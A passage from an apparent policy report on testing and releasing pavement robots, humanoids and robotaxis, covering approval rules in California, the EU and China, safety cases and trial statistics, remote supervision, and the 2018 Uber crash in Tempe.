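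In April 2025 the DMV proposed revising these rules to require at least 50,000 test miles for an ordinary car before the company can move to the next step. That distance is enough to reveal common faults, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes, which happen about once in 80 million miles on American roads.

A company that wants to carry paying passengers needs separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. In early 2024, the DMV had already approved Waymo's cars for large parts of San Mateo County, but the company was still waiting for the commission, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. County supervisors, who have less power over driverless taxis than over robot waiters, could only vote to support a bill for more local control.

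San Diego had the same experience in 2026. The commission approved Waymo's service there despite a formal protest from the public transport authority, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). The city council responded in September with a resolution asking the state to allow more local control, the companies to avoid cycle lanes, and the airport to ban driverless cars. Waymo's representative replied that the company had trained nearly 300 local emergency workers and tested at the airport for three months.

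The state could keep the power to approve driverless cars and let cities close particular streets to them at particular times. Separate driving rules for each city would be unworkable, because a taxi crosses many city boundaries in a day and San Mateo County alone has 20 cities and towns. But local fire crews know which streets they need, and in July the federal road safety agency found a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services.

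California has mostly chosen to strengthen enforcement. A 2024 law, AB 1777, lets police act when a driverless car breaks traffic rules. The Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024), who sponsored the law, said this gives the DMV more information for adjusting permits after repeated problems. The DMV can also suspend a permit, as it did with the company Cruise in 2023.

From 1 July 2028 another California law, SB 1246, will penalise companies whose cars block emergency services for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Companies will need local technicians who can reach a stranded car and, during a system-wide failure, must tell local authorities where their cars are. In December 2025 several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of San Francisco's roads when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Pavement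 robots could also fail together, so their permits should likewise require someone nearby who can move them.

### Sandboxes and real-world testing in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time under an agreed plan. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the Act, but remains liable for any damage. The authority can suspend testing if it finds a significant risk that cannot be adequately reduced. Every member state must take part in at least one sandbox, though the Omnibus postponed the original deadline of August 2026.

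Article 60 covers real-world testing, outside a sandbox, of AI for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. The company submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may start, unless national law rules out such tacit approval. Testing may last up to six months and may be extended once, by up to six more. The company must normally register the test, have qualified people oversee it, and obtain informed consent from participants, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

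The consent rule is hard to apply on a street because the Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, and it is unclear whether a pedestrian who walks past a robot is participating. Counting passers-by as subjects would make a test on an ordinary pavement practically impossible, but excluding them would limit the rule's protection to volunteers and leave out people who never chose to be there. A company can avoid the problem in its first trials by closing a short stretch of pavement and inviting volunteers.

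Article 60 also requires that people can reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is possible when a system rejects a job applicant, but not when a robot falls onto a child. The closest equivalent for a robot is a stop that works before contact, combined with limits on speed and mass.

Most robots do not fall under Article 60, because the Omnibus took machinery out of most of the AI Act. Under Article 60a, real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery depend on each member state, and the rules on sandboxes do not yet apply to machinery. A robot that identifies strangers by their faces may still fall under Article 60 through Annex III.

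The German company that wants to test its walking robot on a street in spring 2028 may therefore find no approval under the AI Act to apply for. The high-risk rules for AI in products will not yet apply, and may never cover its robot. The decision would then rest with the local road authority, which may be used to handling scaffolding and street markets but know very little about the software that keeps a robot balanced. The company would do well to give the authority a testing plan of the kind Article 60 describes, even if no law requires one.

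### China's standards, register and local permits

China has the most humanoids and has started with standards and registration. In early 2026 a committee under the industry ministry published a framework setting out which standards the country needs for humanoids and embodied AI, including standards for safety and ethics. The framework does not itself set a distance that parks must keep between children and robots. The manager who told 中国新闻周刊 that his precautions were voluntary was speaking months after it was published.

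The country also has a register that gives humanoids a digital identity. It contained more than 28,000 robots by June 2026, nearly twice the estimated world total for 2025, so it probably includes many machines built in 2026. An identity that stays with the robot can help investigators find its manufacturer and owner, and help buyers check whether a second-hand machine has been recalled. But registration does not require a test in the place where the robot will work, so it cannot replace a permit.

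Some Chinese cities issue permits for street tests, mainly for delivery vehicles. In May 2021 a test zone in Beijing's Yizhuang district assigned vehicle codes to driverless delivery vans from JD, Meituan and Neolix. The zone treated the vans much like bicycles and limited them to 15 kilometres an hour. Because the permission named the companies, the vehicles and the area, the authorities could extend it one district at a time. Humanoids that perform in parks and shopping centres would benefit from a similar permit that also set a minimum distance from the audience.

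## Judging whether the evidence supports release

Whoever approves a trial, whether a city official or the company's safety manager, has to judge whether the evidence about the robot is good enough. A demonstration without an injury is little evidence of safety, because even a dangerous robot can usually operate for an afternoon without hurting anyone.

### A safety case for one street

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Its claims are statements that could turn out to be false, such as that the robot stops before it reaches a pedestrian. The evidence consists of test results, measurements and records, and the argument explains why they support the claims. For example, a thousand successful stops in a dry car park are weak evidence that the robot will stop in time on wet paving, unless the operator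 can explain why the brakes would work equally well there.

For example, a 40 kg wheeled robot delivers parcels along 600 metres of pavement, in daylight, at no more than 1 metre a second, while a remote supervisor watches it. The main claim is that it injures fewer than one person per 10,000 hours. It needs 0.75 metres to stop, assuming the same delay and brakes as the earlier delivery robot.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
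|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches a person | 300 stops on a closed site, wet and dry, in front of dummies of adults, toddlers and wheelchair users | The robot touches a dummy or needs more than 0.75 metres to stop |
| It stays off the road | Kerb-detection tests along the whole street, with video | One wheel crosses the kerb |
| It stops if its computer or radio link fails | Staff disable each in turn at 20 points along the street | It keeps moving at any of them |
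| It leaves room for others when it stops | Measurements of the pavement and timed recoveries by staff | A wheelchair user has to enter the road to pass |

The 300 stops suggest that the failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent. If the robot has to stop for someone once an hour, that rate could mean 100 contacts in 10,000 hours. The operator therefore also has to show that fewer than one contact in a hundred would injure anyone. The robot's low energy (20 joules at full speed) makes injury less likely, but a frail pedestrian could still fall.

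The argument also assumes that the operator has thought of every serious hazard. If a child climbs onto the robot and falls off, the main claim may be false even though all four supporting claims are true. Roadworks that narrow the pavement would invalidate the measurements.

Before the trial, the operator should write down what evidence would defeat the case for release, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. Someone other than the operator should check the evidence against the robot itself, which the CAA did not do with Alauda's aircraft.

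### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. UL published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023. The standard is meant mainly for driverless vehicles and assumes that no person supervises the machine.

A manufacturer that follows UL 4600 has to write a safety case. The standard lists many topics to consider, including machine learning, maintenance, misuse and pedestrian behaviour. The manufacturer must always address some of these topics and may leave out others if it explains why. The standard sets no pass mark, minimum mileage or compulsory type of sensor. An assessor independent of the development team reviews the case.

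The manufacturer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits tied to particular claims. If the robot exceeds a limit in use, the manufacturer must investigate whether the claim is still true. The manufacturer could take several indicators from the last column of the table.

This approach suits new kinds of robot, for which nobody knows the right test yet. Its weakness is that manufacturers largely set their own criteria, so a well-organised safety case may support an undemanding claim. A city that receives a safety case should read the claim before the evidence. The operator of a supervised delivery robot can still use the lists to find hazards it has overlooked.

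### How many hours without an injury are enough

Suppose a robot injures people at an average rate of r per hour. The probability that it injures nobody in n hours is e^(−r × n). A trial without injuries rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would make such a result less than 5 per cent likely. The upper bound is therefore the rate at which

e^(−r × n) = 0.05, which gives r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

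Showing that robots cause fewer than one injury per 10,000 hours of operation takes 30,000 hours without an injury. Twenty robots that each work 8 hours a day would need about 188 days.

That target is fairly lenient, because 20 robots that each injured someone once per 10,000 hours would together hurt someone about every two months. But a robot has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A robot that injures someone every 20,000 hours on average has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 hours without an injury. The operator could allow for one injury by planning a longer trial of about 47,400 hours. The operator has to choose that length in advance, because extending a trial until the result looks good weakens the evidence.

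The calculation assumes that the hours are independent. Twenty robots with the same software don't provide 20 independent tests if low sun blinds all their cameras at the same time. The 30,000 hours may then provide far fewer separate chances to discover a fault than independent hours would.

It also assumes that the software stays the same. With monthly updates, 188 days would cover about six versions, each with about 5,000 hours. If only the latest version's hours count, the operator has shown an injury rate below one per 1,700 hours. The operator may argue that earlier hours still count because an update changed only the screen, but it has to make that argument for every update.

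Finally, the places have to be representative. Suppose the robots spend 29,000 hours in a business park and 1,000 outside a primary school. For the school, the evidence supports only the claim that the injury rate is below one per 333 hours.

The count of injuries must also be complete. A pedestrian who twists an ankle while avoiding a robot may go home without telling anyone. If the operator learns of only half the injuries, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

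### The record of driverless cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

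To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the same 100 cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Google's driverless fleet had covered only about 1.3 million miles at the time.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This is close to the distance in the RAND calculation, which assumes no deaths and no changes to the car. Waymo's total combines miles driven with many software versions. The company does not publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

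The evidence on less severe crashes is much better. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint that no journal has yet reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read reports on 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

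| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% fewer per mile |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Injury crashes | 81% fewer per mile |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Injury crashes | 82% fewer per mile |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer per mile |

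*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's own researchers. They found that, compared with human benchmarks, crash rates were reduced most for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The human baseline is harder to agree on. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive and adds an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas and do not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo still finds a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, and Teoh and colleagues find a reduction of about 76 per cent.

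Empty cars also affect the comparison, because about half of Waymo's cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that covers several companies, estimates that this explains about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that crashes in which an airbag inflates have fallen by a similar 82 per cent. The airbag figure is a good reply, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

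The average human driver is not a demanding standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo cites a comparison in which its cars had 86 per cent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries than even newer human-driven cars.

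A good overall rate can also hide a problem for one group. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's larger dataset now shows 86 per cent fewer crashes that injure cyclists, but a company with only 50 million miles of driving could not have known that.

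There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in these cities. That evidence does not cover other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

No comparable public data on humanoids are widely known, though manufacturers may keep their own records. Sales figures and China's register count robots, not the hours they spend near people. If 15,000 humanoids each spent 10 hours a year among the public and injured ten people in total, the rate would be one injury per 15,000 hours. If they each spent 100 hours and injured the same number, it would be one per 150,000 hours. Nobody can tell from the public figures which rate is closer to the truth. The human baseline would also be very different, because human dancers rarely kick spectators.

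Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells data services, thinks humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in collecting and learning from such data (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). Cass has a commercial interest in saying so, but his estimate is hard to dispute without public mileage or hours.

### Reducing containment step by step

European law has a model for staged release in Directive 2001/18/EC on genetically modified organisms. Under its step-by-step principle, developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, but only if their evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one is safe. A modified crop might move from a greenhouse to a small field trial, then to larger trials and then to the market. The developer needs written consent from an authority before a field trial and again before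 sale.

Some robot companies describe a similar sequence. Grab, which is testing delivery robots in Singapore, starts with simulation, closed and open courses, and a few robots before it considers hundreds, according to MLex (2026). But a sequence satisfies the step-by-step principle only if a bad result at one step can prevent the next. If a company has already announced the launch date, the trial results may have little influence on whether the launch goes ahead.

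Robots are easier to withdraw than GMOs because they do not reproduce. A modified plant can spread its pollen beyond the field, and its descendants may survive after the trial. An operator can collect 20 delivery robots in an afternoon and know that none are left on the street. This supports allowing small robot trials on less evidence than a GMO trial needs, provided the robots cannot cause severe injury before someone withdraws them.

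Large robot fleets carry a risk with no close parallel in crops, because one software update can change a thousand robots overnight, including robots that passed every earlier stage. The operator should therefore apply the principle to updates too, by following the retest on the closed site with a public trial of a few robots. Two robots working 8 hours a day for a week provide only 112 hours of operation. If no one is injured, this rules out an injury rate above about one per 37 hours, so the trial will reveal a common fault but probably miss a rare one.

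The directive also gives the decision to someone other than the developer. Many robot operators make that decision themselves, even though they lose money every week that release is delayed. Where no authority has to consent, an insurer or an outside assessor could at least confirm that the robot met the conditions for the next stage.

### Conditions for moving up or back

Near misses and interventions are more common than injuries, so they provide useful evidence sooner. The next table lists proposed conditions for replacing an on-site supervisor with a remote one after 3,000 hours of public trials. All the limits are illustrative. A near miss here means the robot passes within 50 centimetres of a person at more than 0.5 metres a second.

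| Measure | Move up if | Move back if | How an operator could improve the figure unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions by the supervisor | Fewer than 1 per 100 hours, and none prevented a likely injury | More than 1 per 20 hours in any week | Tell supervisors to wait longer before they step in |
| Boundary violations | None in 3,000 hours | The robot enters a road or leaves the buffer | Move the boundary outwards, or rely on the robot's own position estimate |
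| Falls | None in 3,000 hours | One fall within reach of a bystander | Have a handler catch the robot, or record a collapse as a controlled stop |
| Near misses | Fewer than 1 per 100 hours | The monthly rate doubles, or a child is involved | Count only the people the robot detected |

With no events in 3,000 hours, the upper bound on the event rate is one per 1,000 hours. That rate may be acceptable for falls onto an empty pavement but not for falls onto a child. A heavy humanoid should therefore face stricter limits than a small delivery robot.

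An operator can make all four rates look better by counting hours in which little could go wrong. Suppose a robot has 30 near misses in 1,000 hours of movement, or 3 per 100 hours. If the operator adds 2,000 hours of waiting outside restaurants, the rate falls to 1 per 100. Night shifts on empty streets also lower the rate. The operator should count only hours when the robot is moving, and also report near misses per thousand people it passes.

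Comparing the measures can also reveal tricks. If interventions fall while near misses rise, the supervisors have probably become slower to act. Reviewers can check the robot's account of its position and the people it passed against footage from an independent street camera. The operator should set all definitions before the trial and keep the original recordings for an outside reviewer.

Crash reports for driverless cars show why the recordings matter. Federal data on the point of contact indicated that the driverless car struck the other party in 26 crashes. A language model that Jang used to read the companies' written descriptions identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. The companies may not have meant to mislead, but someone who relied on their descriptions would have missed most of the cases.

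Limits also need to fit the robot's task. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports three years of tests on robots that cleaned a park, cleaned a pedestrian underpass or helped visitors in a library. As the tests moved from controlled conditions to public operation, the team found that uniform measures captured only some of the difficulties that appeared. It recommends a shared procedure for choosing measures, with safety always among them, instead of one fixed list for every robot.

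Returning a robot to stricter containment should require less evidence than giving it more freedom. A supervisor who sees a robot roll into a road should be able to return it to the closed site that day, without waiting for enough operating hours to calculate an incident rate.

### Getting evidence before going outside

An operator needs evidence of how a robot behaves outside containment to justify releasing it, but cannot collect that evidence without letting the robot out. Simulation, closed sites and independent testing can supply part of the evidence for release beforehand.

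Simulation is especially useful for finding bad software. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated tests of the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The module crashed about 2,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. Software with such a result should stay off the road until someone has explained the result. A good result would have been less conclusive, because the module received perfect information about traffic lights and nearby objects, which a real car has to obtain from its sensors.

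Simulation can also repeat events that are too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are evidence of how the software handles known kinds of crash, but they cannot show whether driverless cars would cause new kinds.

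Tests on a closed site use real sensors, brakes and surfaces. Staff can push dummies in front of the robot hundreds of times, spray the ground with water and disconnect the radio. Memmesheimer and colleagues note that industrial tests of person detection use standard objects, such as black cylinders that represent a standing or lying person. These tests assume that people are healthy adults who have received safety instructions. The operator of a pavement robot has to add smaller dummies, pushchairs and groups of people, but the dummies still will not behave like children.

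Independent testers can repeat the operator's measurements and try conditions the operator did not choose. They also have less reason to avoid tests the robot might fail, though they cannot make up for a lack of street experience. In the German project, specialists in occupational safety and product certification adapted industrial test procedures for public places.

The operator cannot yet show that the injury rate is low, which is a reason to make the first outside trial less dangerous. At 0.5 metres a second, the 40 kg robot has 5 joules of kinetic energy, a quarter of what it has at full speed. The operator can keep this low speed and an on-site supervisor when the trial moves from volunteers to the public.

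Before removing the on-site supervisor, the operator should put a remote supervisor in charge and have the on-site supervisor step in only to prevent harm. Each time the on-site supervisor steps in, the operator can check the recordings to see whether the remote supervisor had also noticed the danger and sent a stop command in time. This lets the operator test remote supervision while someone is still beside the robot to stop it.

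## Supervising the robot outside the facility

An operator who sends a robot into a public place has to decide who watches it, from where, and how that person can stop it. Someone beside the robot sees more than someone at a screen but usually costs more, and either may stop paying attention. In 2018 a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian, the first known death of this kind, after its supervisor had stopped watching.

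### Four forms of supervision

An on-site supervisor stays near the robot and carries a stop control. A remote driver steers the robot over a communications link. A remote adviser leaves the driving to the robot's software and responds to its requests for guidance, for example by confirming that the robot may pass a parked lorry. Automatic monitoring stops the robot if a measurement, such as speed or distance to the nearest object, passes a set limit.

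| Form | What it can detect | Typical time to act | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site supervisor | The whole scene, including people approaching from behind | About 1 second | Hidden software faults, and anything that happens during a distraction |
| Remote driver | What the cameras show, slightly late | 1 to 2 seconds | Blind spots, and everything if the link fails |
| Remote adviser | The camera view, usually after the robot asks for help | Seconds to minutes | Dangers that the robot has not recognised |
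| Automatic monitoring | Whatever its sensors measure | Tenths of a second | Dangers that its designers did not foresee |

The times are rough and assume the person is paying attention. A remote adviser offers the least protection against a sudden accident. If the software mistakes a crouching child for a plastic bag, it detects no problem that would trigger a request for help, so the adviser may not learn of the danger until after the collision.

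Operators should combine forms of supervision that detect different problems. For example, a remote driver can notice that a child is about to climb onto the robot, while automatic monitoring stops the robot if the driver's link fails. The robot also needs an independent stop mechanism in case its main computer no longer responds to either the driver or the monitoring system.

### The distance before a remote stop

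For example, a robot is moving along a pavement at 1.5 metres a second when a remote supervisor sees a hazard. The link delay for the video and the returning command totals 0.3 seconds, the supervisor takes 1 second to react, and the robot then brakes evenly for 1 second. As in the buffer calculation, the robot moves at full speed until it starts braking and averages half that speed while braking, so it travels 1.5 × 1.3 + 0.75 = 2.7 metres. The table gives illustrative figures for other assumptions.

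| Case | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own sensor triggers the stop after 0.2 seconds | 0.3 + 0.75 | 1.05 m |
| An on-site supervisor presses a button, with no link delay | 1.5 + 0.75 | 2.25 m |
| A remote supervisor sends the command | 1.95 + 0.75 | 2.7 m |
| The robot travels at 3 m/s and brakes just as hard | 3.9 + 3 | 6.9 m |
| The remote supervisor looks away for 5 seconds first | 9.45 + 0.75 | 10.2 m |

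A supervisor standing beside the robot shortens its stopping distance by only 45 centimetres compared with a remote supervisor. The main advantage of being on site is that the supervisor can see trouble earlier and step between the robot and a child. Neither supervisor could stop the robot in time if someone stepped out 1.5 metres ahead, so the robot has to handle such cases itself.

In 2017, San Francisco required an operator within 30 feet of each delivery robot and limited the robots to 3 miles an hour and each company to three robots. If a robot moved away at that speed, an operator who started 30 feet behind, took a second to react and jogged after it at 3 metres a second would catch it after it had gone about 10 metres. With a handheld stop control, the operator could halt it within about 2 metres. A rule about the operator's distance therefore also needs a rule about the stop control,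 and the operator needs a clear view of the robot on a crowded pavement.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. This account follows the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

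| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
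| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 miles an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected the woman early enough, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would continue across the road. The software also did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

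Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited one second for the danger to pass or the operator to take over. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact. The design relied on the operator to act during the delay but did not alert her when it began.

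The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two radar systems might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reached a similar conclusion after testing with a dummy on a closed course.

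The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It named the operator's failure to watch as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

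The investigators also blamed Uber for not guarding against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Complacency is also a problem for anyone supervising a robot that is improving, because a supervisor who has to intervene only once a month gets fewer reminders to watch than one who intervenes every hour, and may be unprepared when the robot fails.

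### What Uber had changed before the crash

Each test car originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person. This allowed it to run more cars, but left no one else in the car to notice if the operator was watching television instead of the road. A new tablet made recording easier, though the operator had to look away from the road to use it.

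Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the video. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Finding so many violations through occasional checks should have led Uber to check regularly, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash. The company had no safety division, and Arizona had no safety-focused approval process that might have exposed these gaps.

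When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 miles an hour. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and let its own software brake hard to soften an impact. An inward-facing camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat.

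A camera can detect when someone looks away from the road, but not when they are watching it without paying attention. Airports address a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording which ones staff miss. The operator of a pavement robot could test its remote supervisors with staged hazards, as long as the tests never hide the real camera view.

### How many robots one person can supervise

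A remote adviser who helps several robots may be busy when another robot asks. Suppose each robot asks for help once an hour, at random, and each request takes 3 minutes on average. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before help begins is

W = S × u/(1 − u)

where S is the average time per request and u is the share of the adviser's time that requests take up. With 10 robots, requests take up 30 minutes of every hour, so u is 0.5 and the wait is 3 minutes.

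| Robots | Share of time busy | Average wait, simplest model | Average wait if stopped robots make no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

In the simplest model, requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are already waiting. This is too pessimistic for a small fleet, because a robot that is waiting for help cannot run into further trouble. The last column shows results from a model in which each robot asks for help once per hour of unassisted operation. In both models, robots wait for minutes, so each needs somewhere to wait without blocking a wheelchair or a fire engine.

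Both models assume that robots request help independently. If a power cut or faulty update stops 10 robots at once, and the adviser spends 3 minutes on each, the last robot waits 27 minutes and the average wait is 13.5. Sharing the work among several advisers helps much less when robots stop together. In the simplest model, if two advisers share 20 robots instead of taking 10 each, the average wait for random requests falls from 3 minutes to 1. But if all 20 robots stop at once, the last two still wait 27 minutes.

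During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo cars stood in the road while they waited for people to answer their requests. The company said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a person's confirmation before proceeding, and that the power cut caused a surge of these requests, which delayed the answers. Operators should therefore plan staffing for the largest number of robots that could plausibly need help at once, as well as for an average day.

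### Several robots in one building

Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024) is an earlier example of supervising many robots at once. One AI model described the images from a robot's camera, and another proposed tasks for the robot. More than 20 robots in several buildings recorded 77,000 attempts. People teleoperated the robots in some attempts, and the robots' own software controlled them in the rest.

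The researchers described the robots as working with minimal human supervision, but Google DeepMind said that it kept every active robot within sight of a supervisor who had a physical switch to deactivate it. It also said that the robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints became too high. The robots had wheels and a single arm, so they could stop without falling over.

The trials support having one person watch several slow robots in the same room. They provide little evidence for one person watching robots on several different streets, because that person cannot see them all directly or reach them quickly.

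### Current practice with robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. In January 2026 it started offering some rides without a monitor. The company said it would begin with a few unmonitored cars among the monitored ones and increase the share of unmonitored cars over time.

That is a sensible way to stage the change, but Tesla did not announce how often the monitors had intervened or what would have happened if they hadn't. Without that information, nobody outside the company can judge whether the cars were ready. Removing the monitor also means that remote staff have to deal with a stranded car. Tesla allows them to drive a car remotely as a last resort, according to Engadget.

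Waymo says its remote assistants give advice and do not drive. In February 2026 it told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half the assistants worked in the Philippines.

The ratio of cars to staff is a weak indicator of safety unless the number and length of requests are also known. If each request took 3 minutes, this staff could handle 1,400 requests an hour, or about one per car every two hours. If each took 30 seconds, the staff could handle nearly three per car every hour.

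### California's law on remote drivers

From 1 July 2028, California will require anyone who drives an autonomous vehicle remotely to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in the state for that type of vehicle. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), defines a remote driver as someone who does some or all of the fallback driving in real time, including steering and braking. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or new goals without driving it.

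The location and licence rules do not apply to remote assistants, so Waymo could keep employing them abroad. Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. In June the Assembly Committee on Transportation (2026) analysed a version that set requirements for assistants as well as drivers. The Office of Senator Cortese, who wrote the bill, said it would require both groups to be in the United States and hold California licences.

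The law gives communication delay as a reason for keeping remote staff in the country. Its opening findings still apply this reasoning to people who provide "remote input", although the binding rule covers only drivers. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 0.11 seconds to travel from California to Manila and back, and a car going 25 miles an hour covers 1.2 metres in that time. The delay matters when someone is steering, but hardly matters when an assistant advises a car that has already stopped. The findings also mention a better argument for including assistants, which is that they should know California's traffic rules.

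An earlier version of the California law would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, according to the Legislature's analysis. For 300 cars, that would mean 100 people on duty, compared with about seven at Waymo's reported ratio. The final law replaces the fixed ratio with a requirement that manufacturers have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions identified in their own planning.

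This is better than a fixed ratio because the number of staff needed depends on how often the cars need help. But a company that underestimates how many cars could fail at once will plan for too little capacity. The duty to respond immediately does not apply when a wider telecommunications failure cuts the car's connection. A power cut could cause such a failure, so the car needs a way to get out of traffic without help.

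Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). That is fast enough for a firefighter who needs a stationary car moved, but much too slow to prevent a collision.

### Remote drivers in the home

In October 2025 the robot maker 1X opened orders for Neo, a 30 kg household humanoid priced at $20,000. If Neo cannot do a chore by itself, the owner can schedule a session for a 1X employee to control it remotely. The company said the employee would need the owner's permission, and that owners could set no-go zones and blur people in the video.

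Blurring protects privacy but may make it harder for the remote driver to tell whether a toddler is reaching for the robot's hand. One solution is to show the driver a plain, faceless outline of each person and their distance from the robot.

A remote driver also cannot lift the robot off someone or turn off a hot pan if the link fails. The resident may be the only person who can do so, so the company should teach at least one adult to stop the robot and run remote sessions only when that adult is at home and awake. San Mateo County's supervisor requirement does not cover private homes.

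### A humanoid among children in Brooklyn

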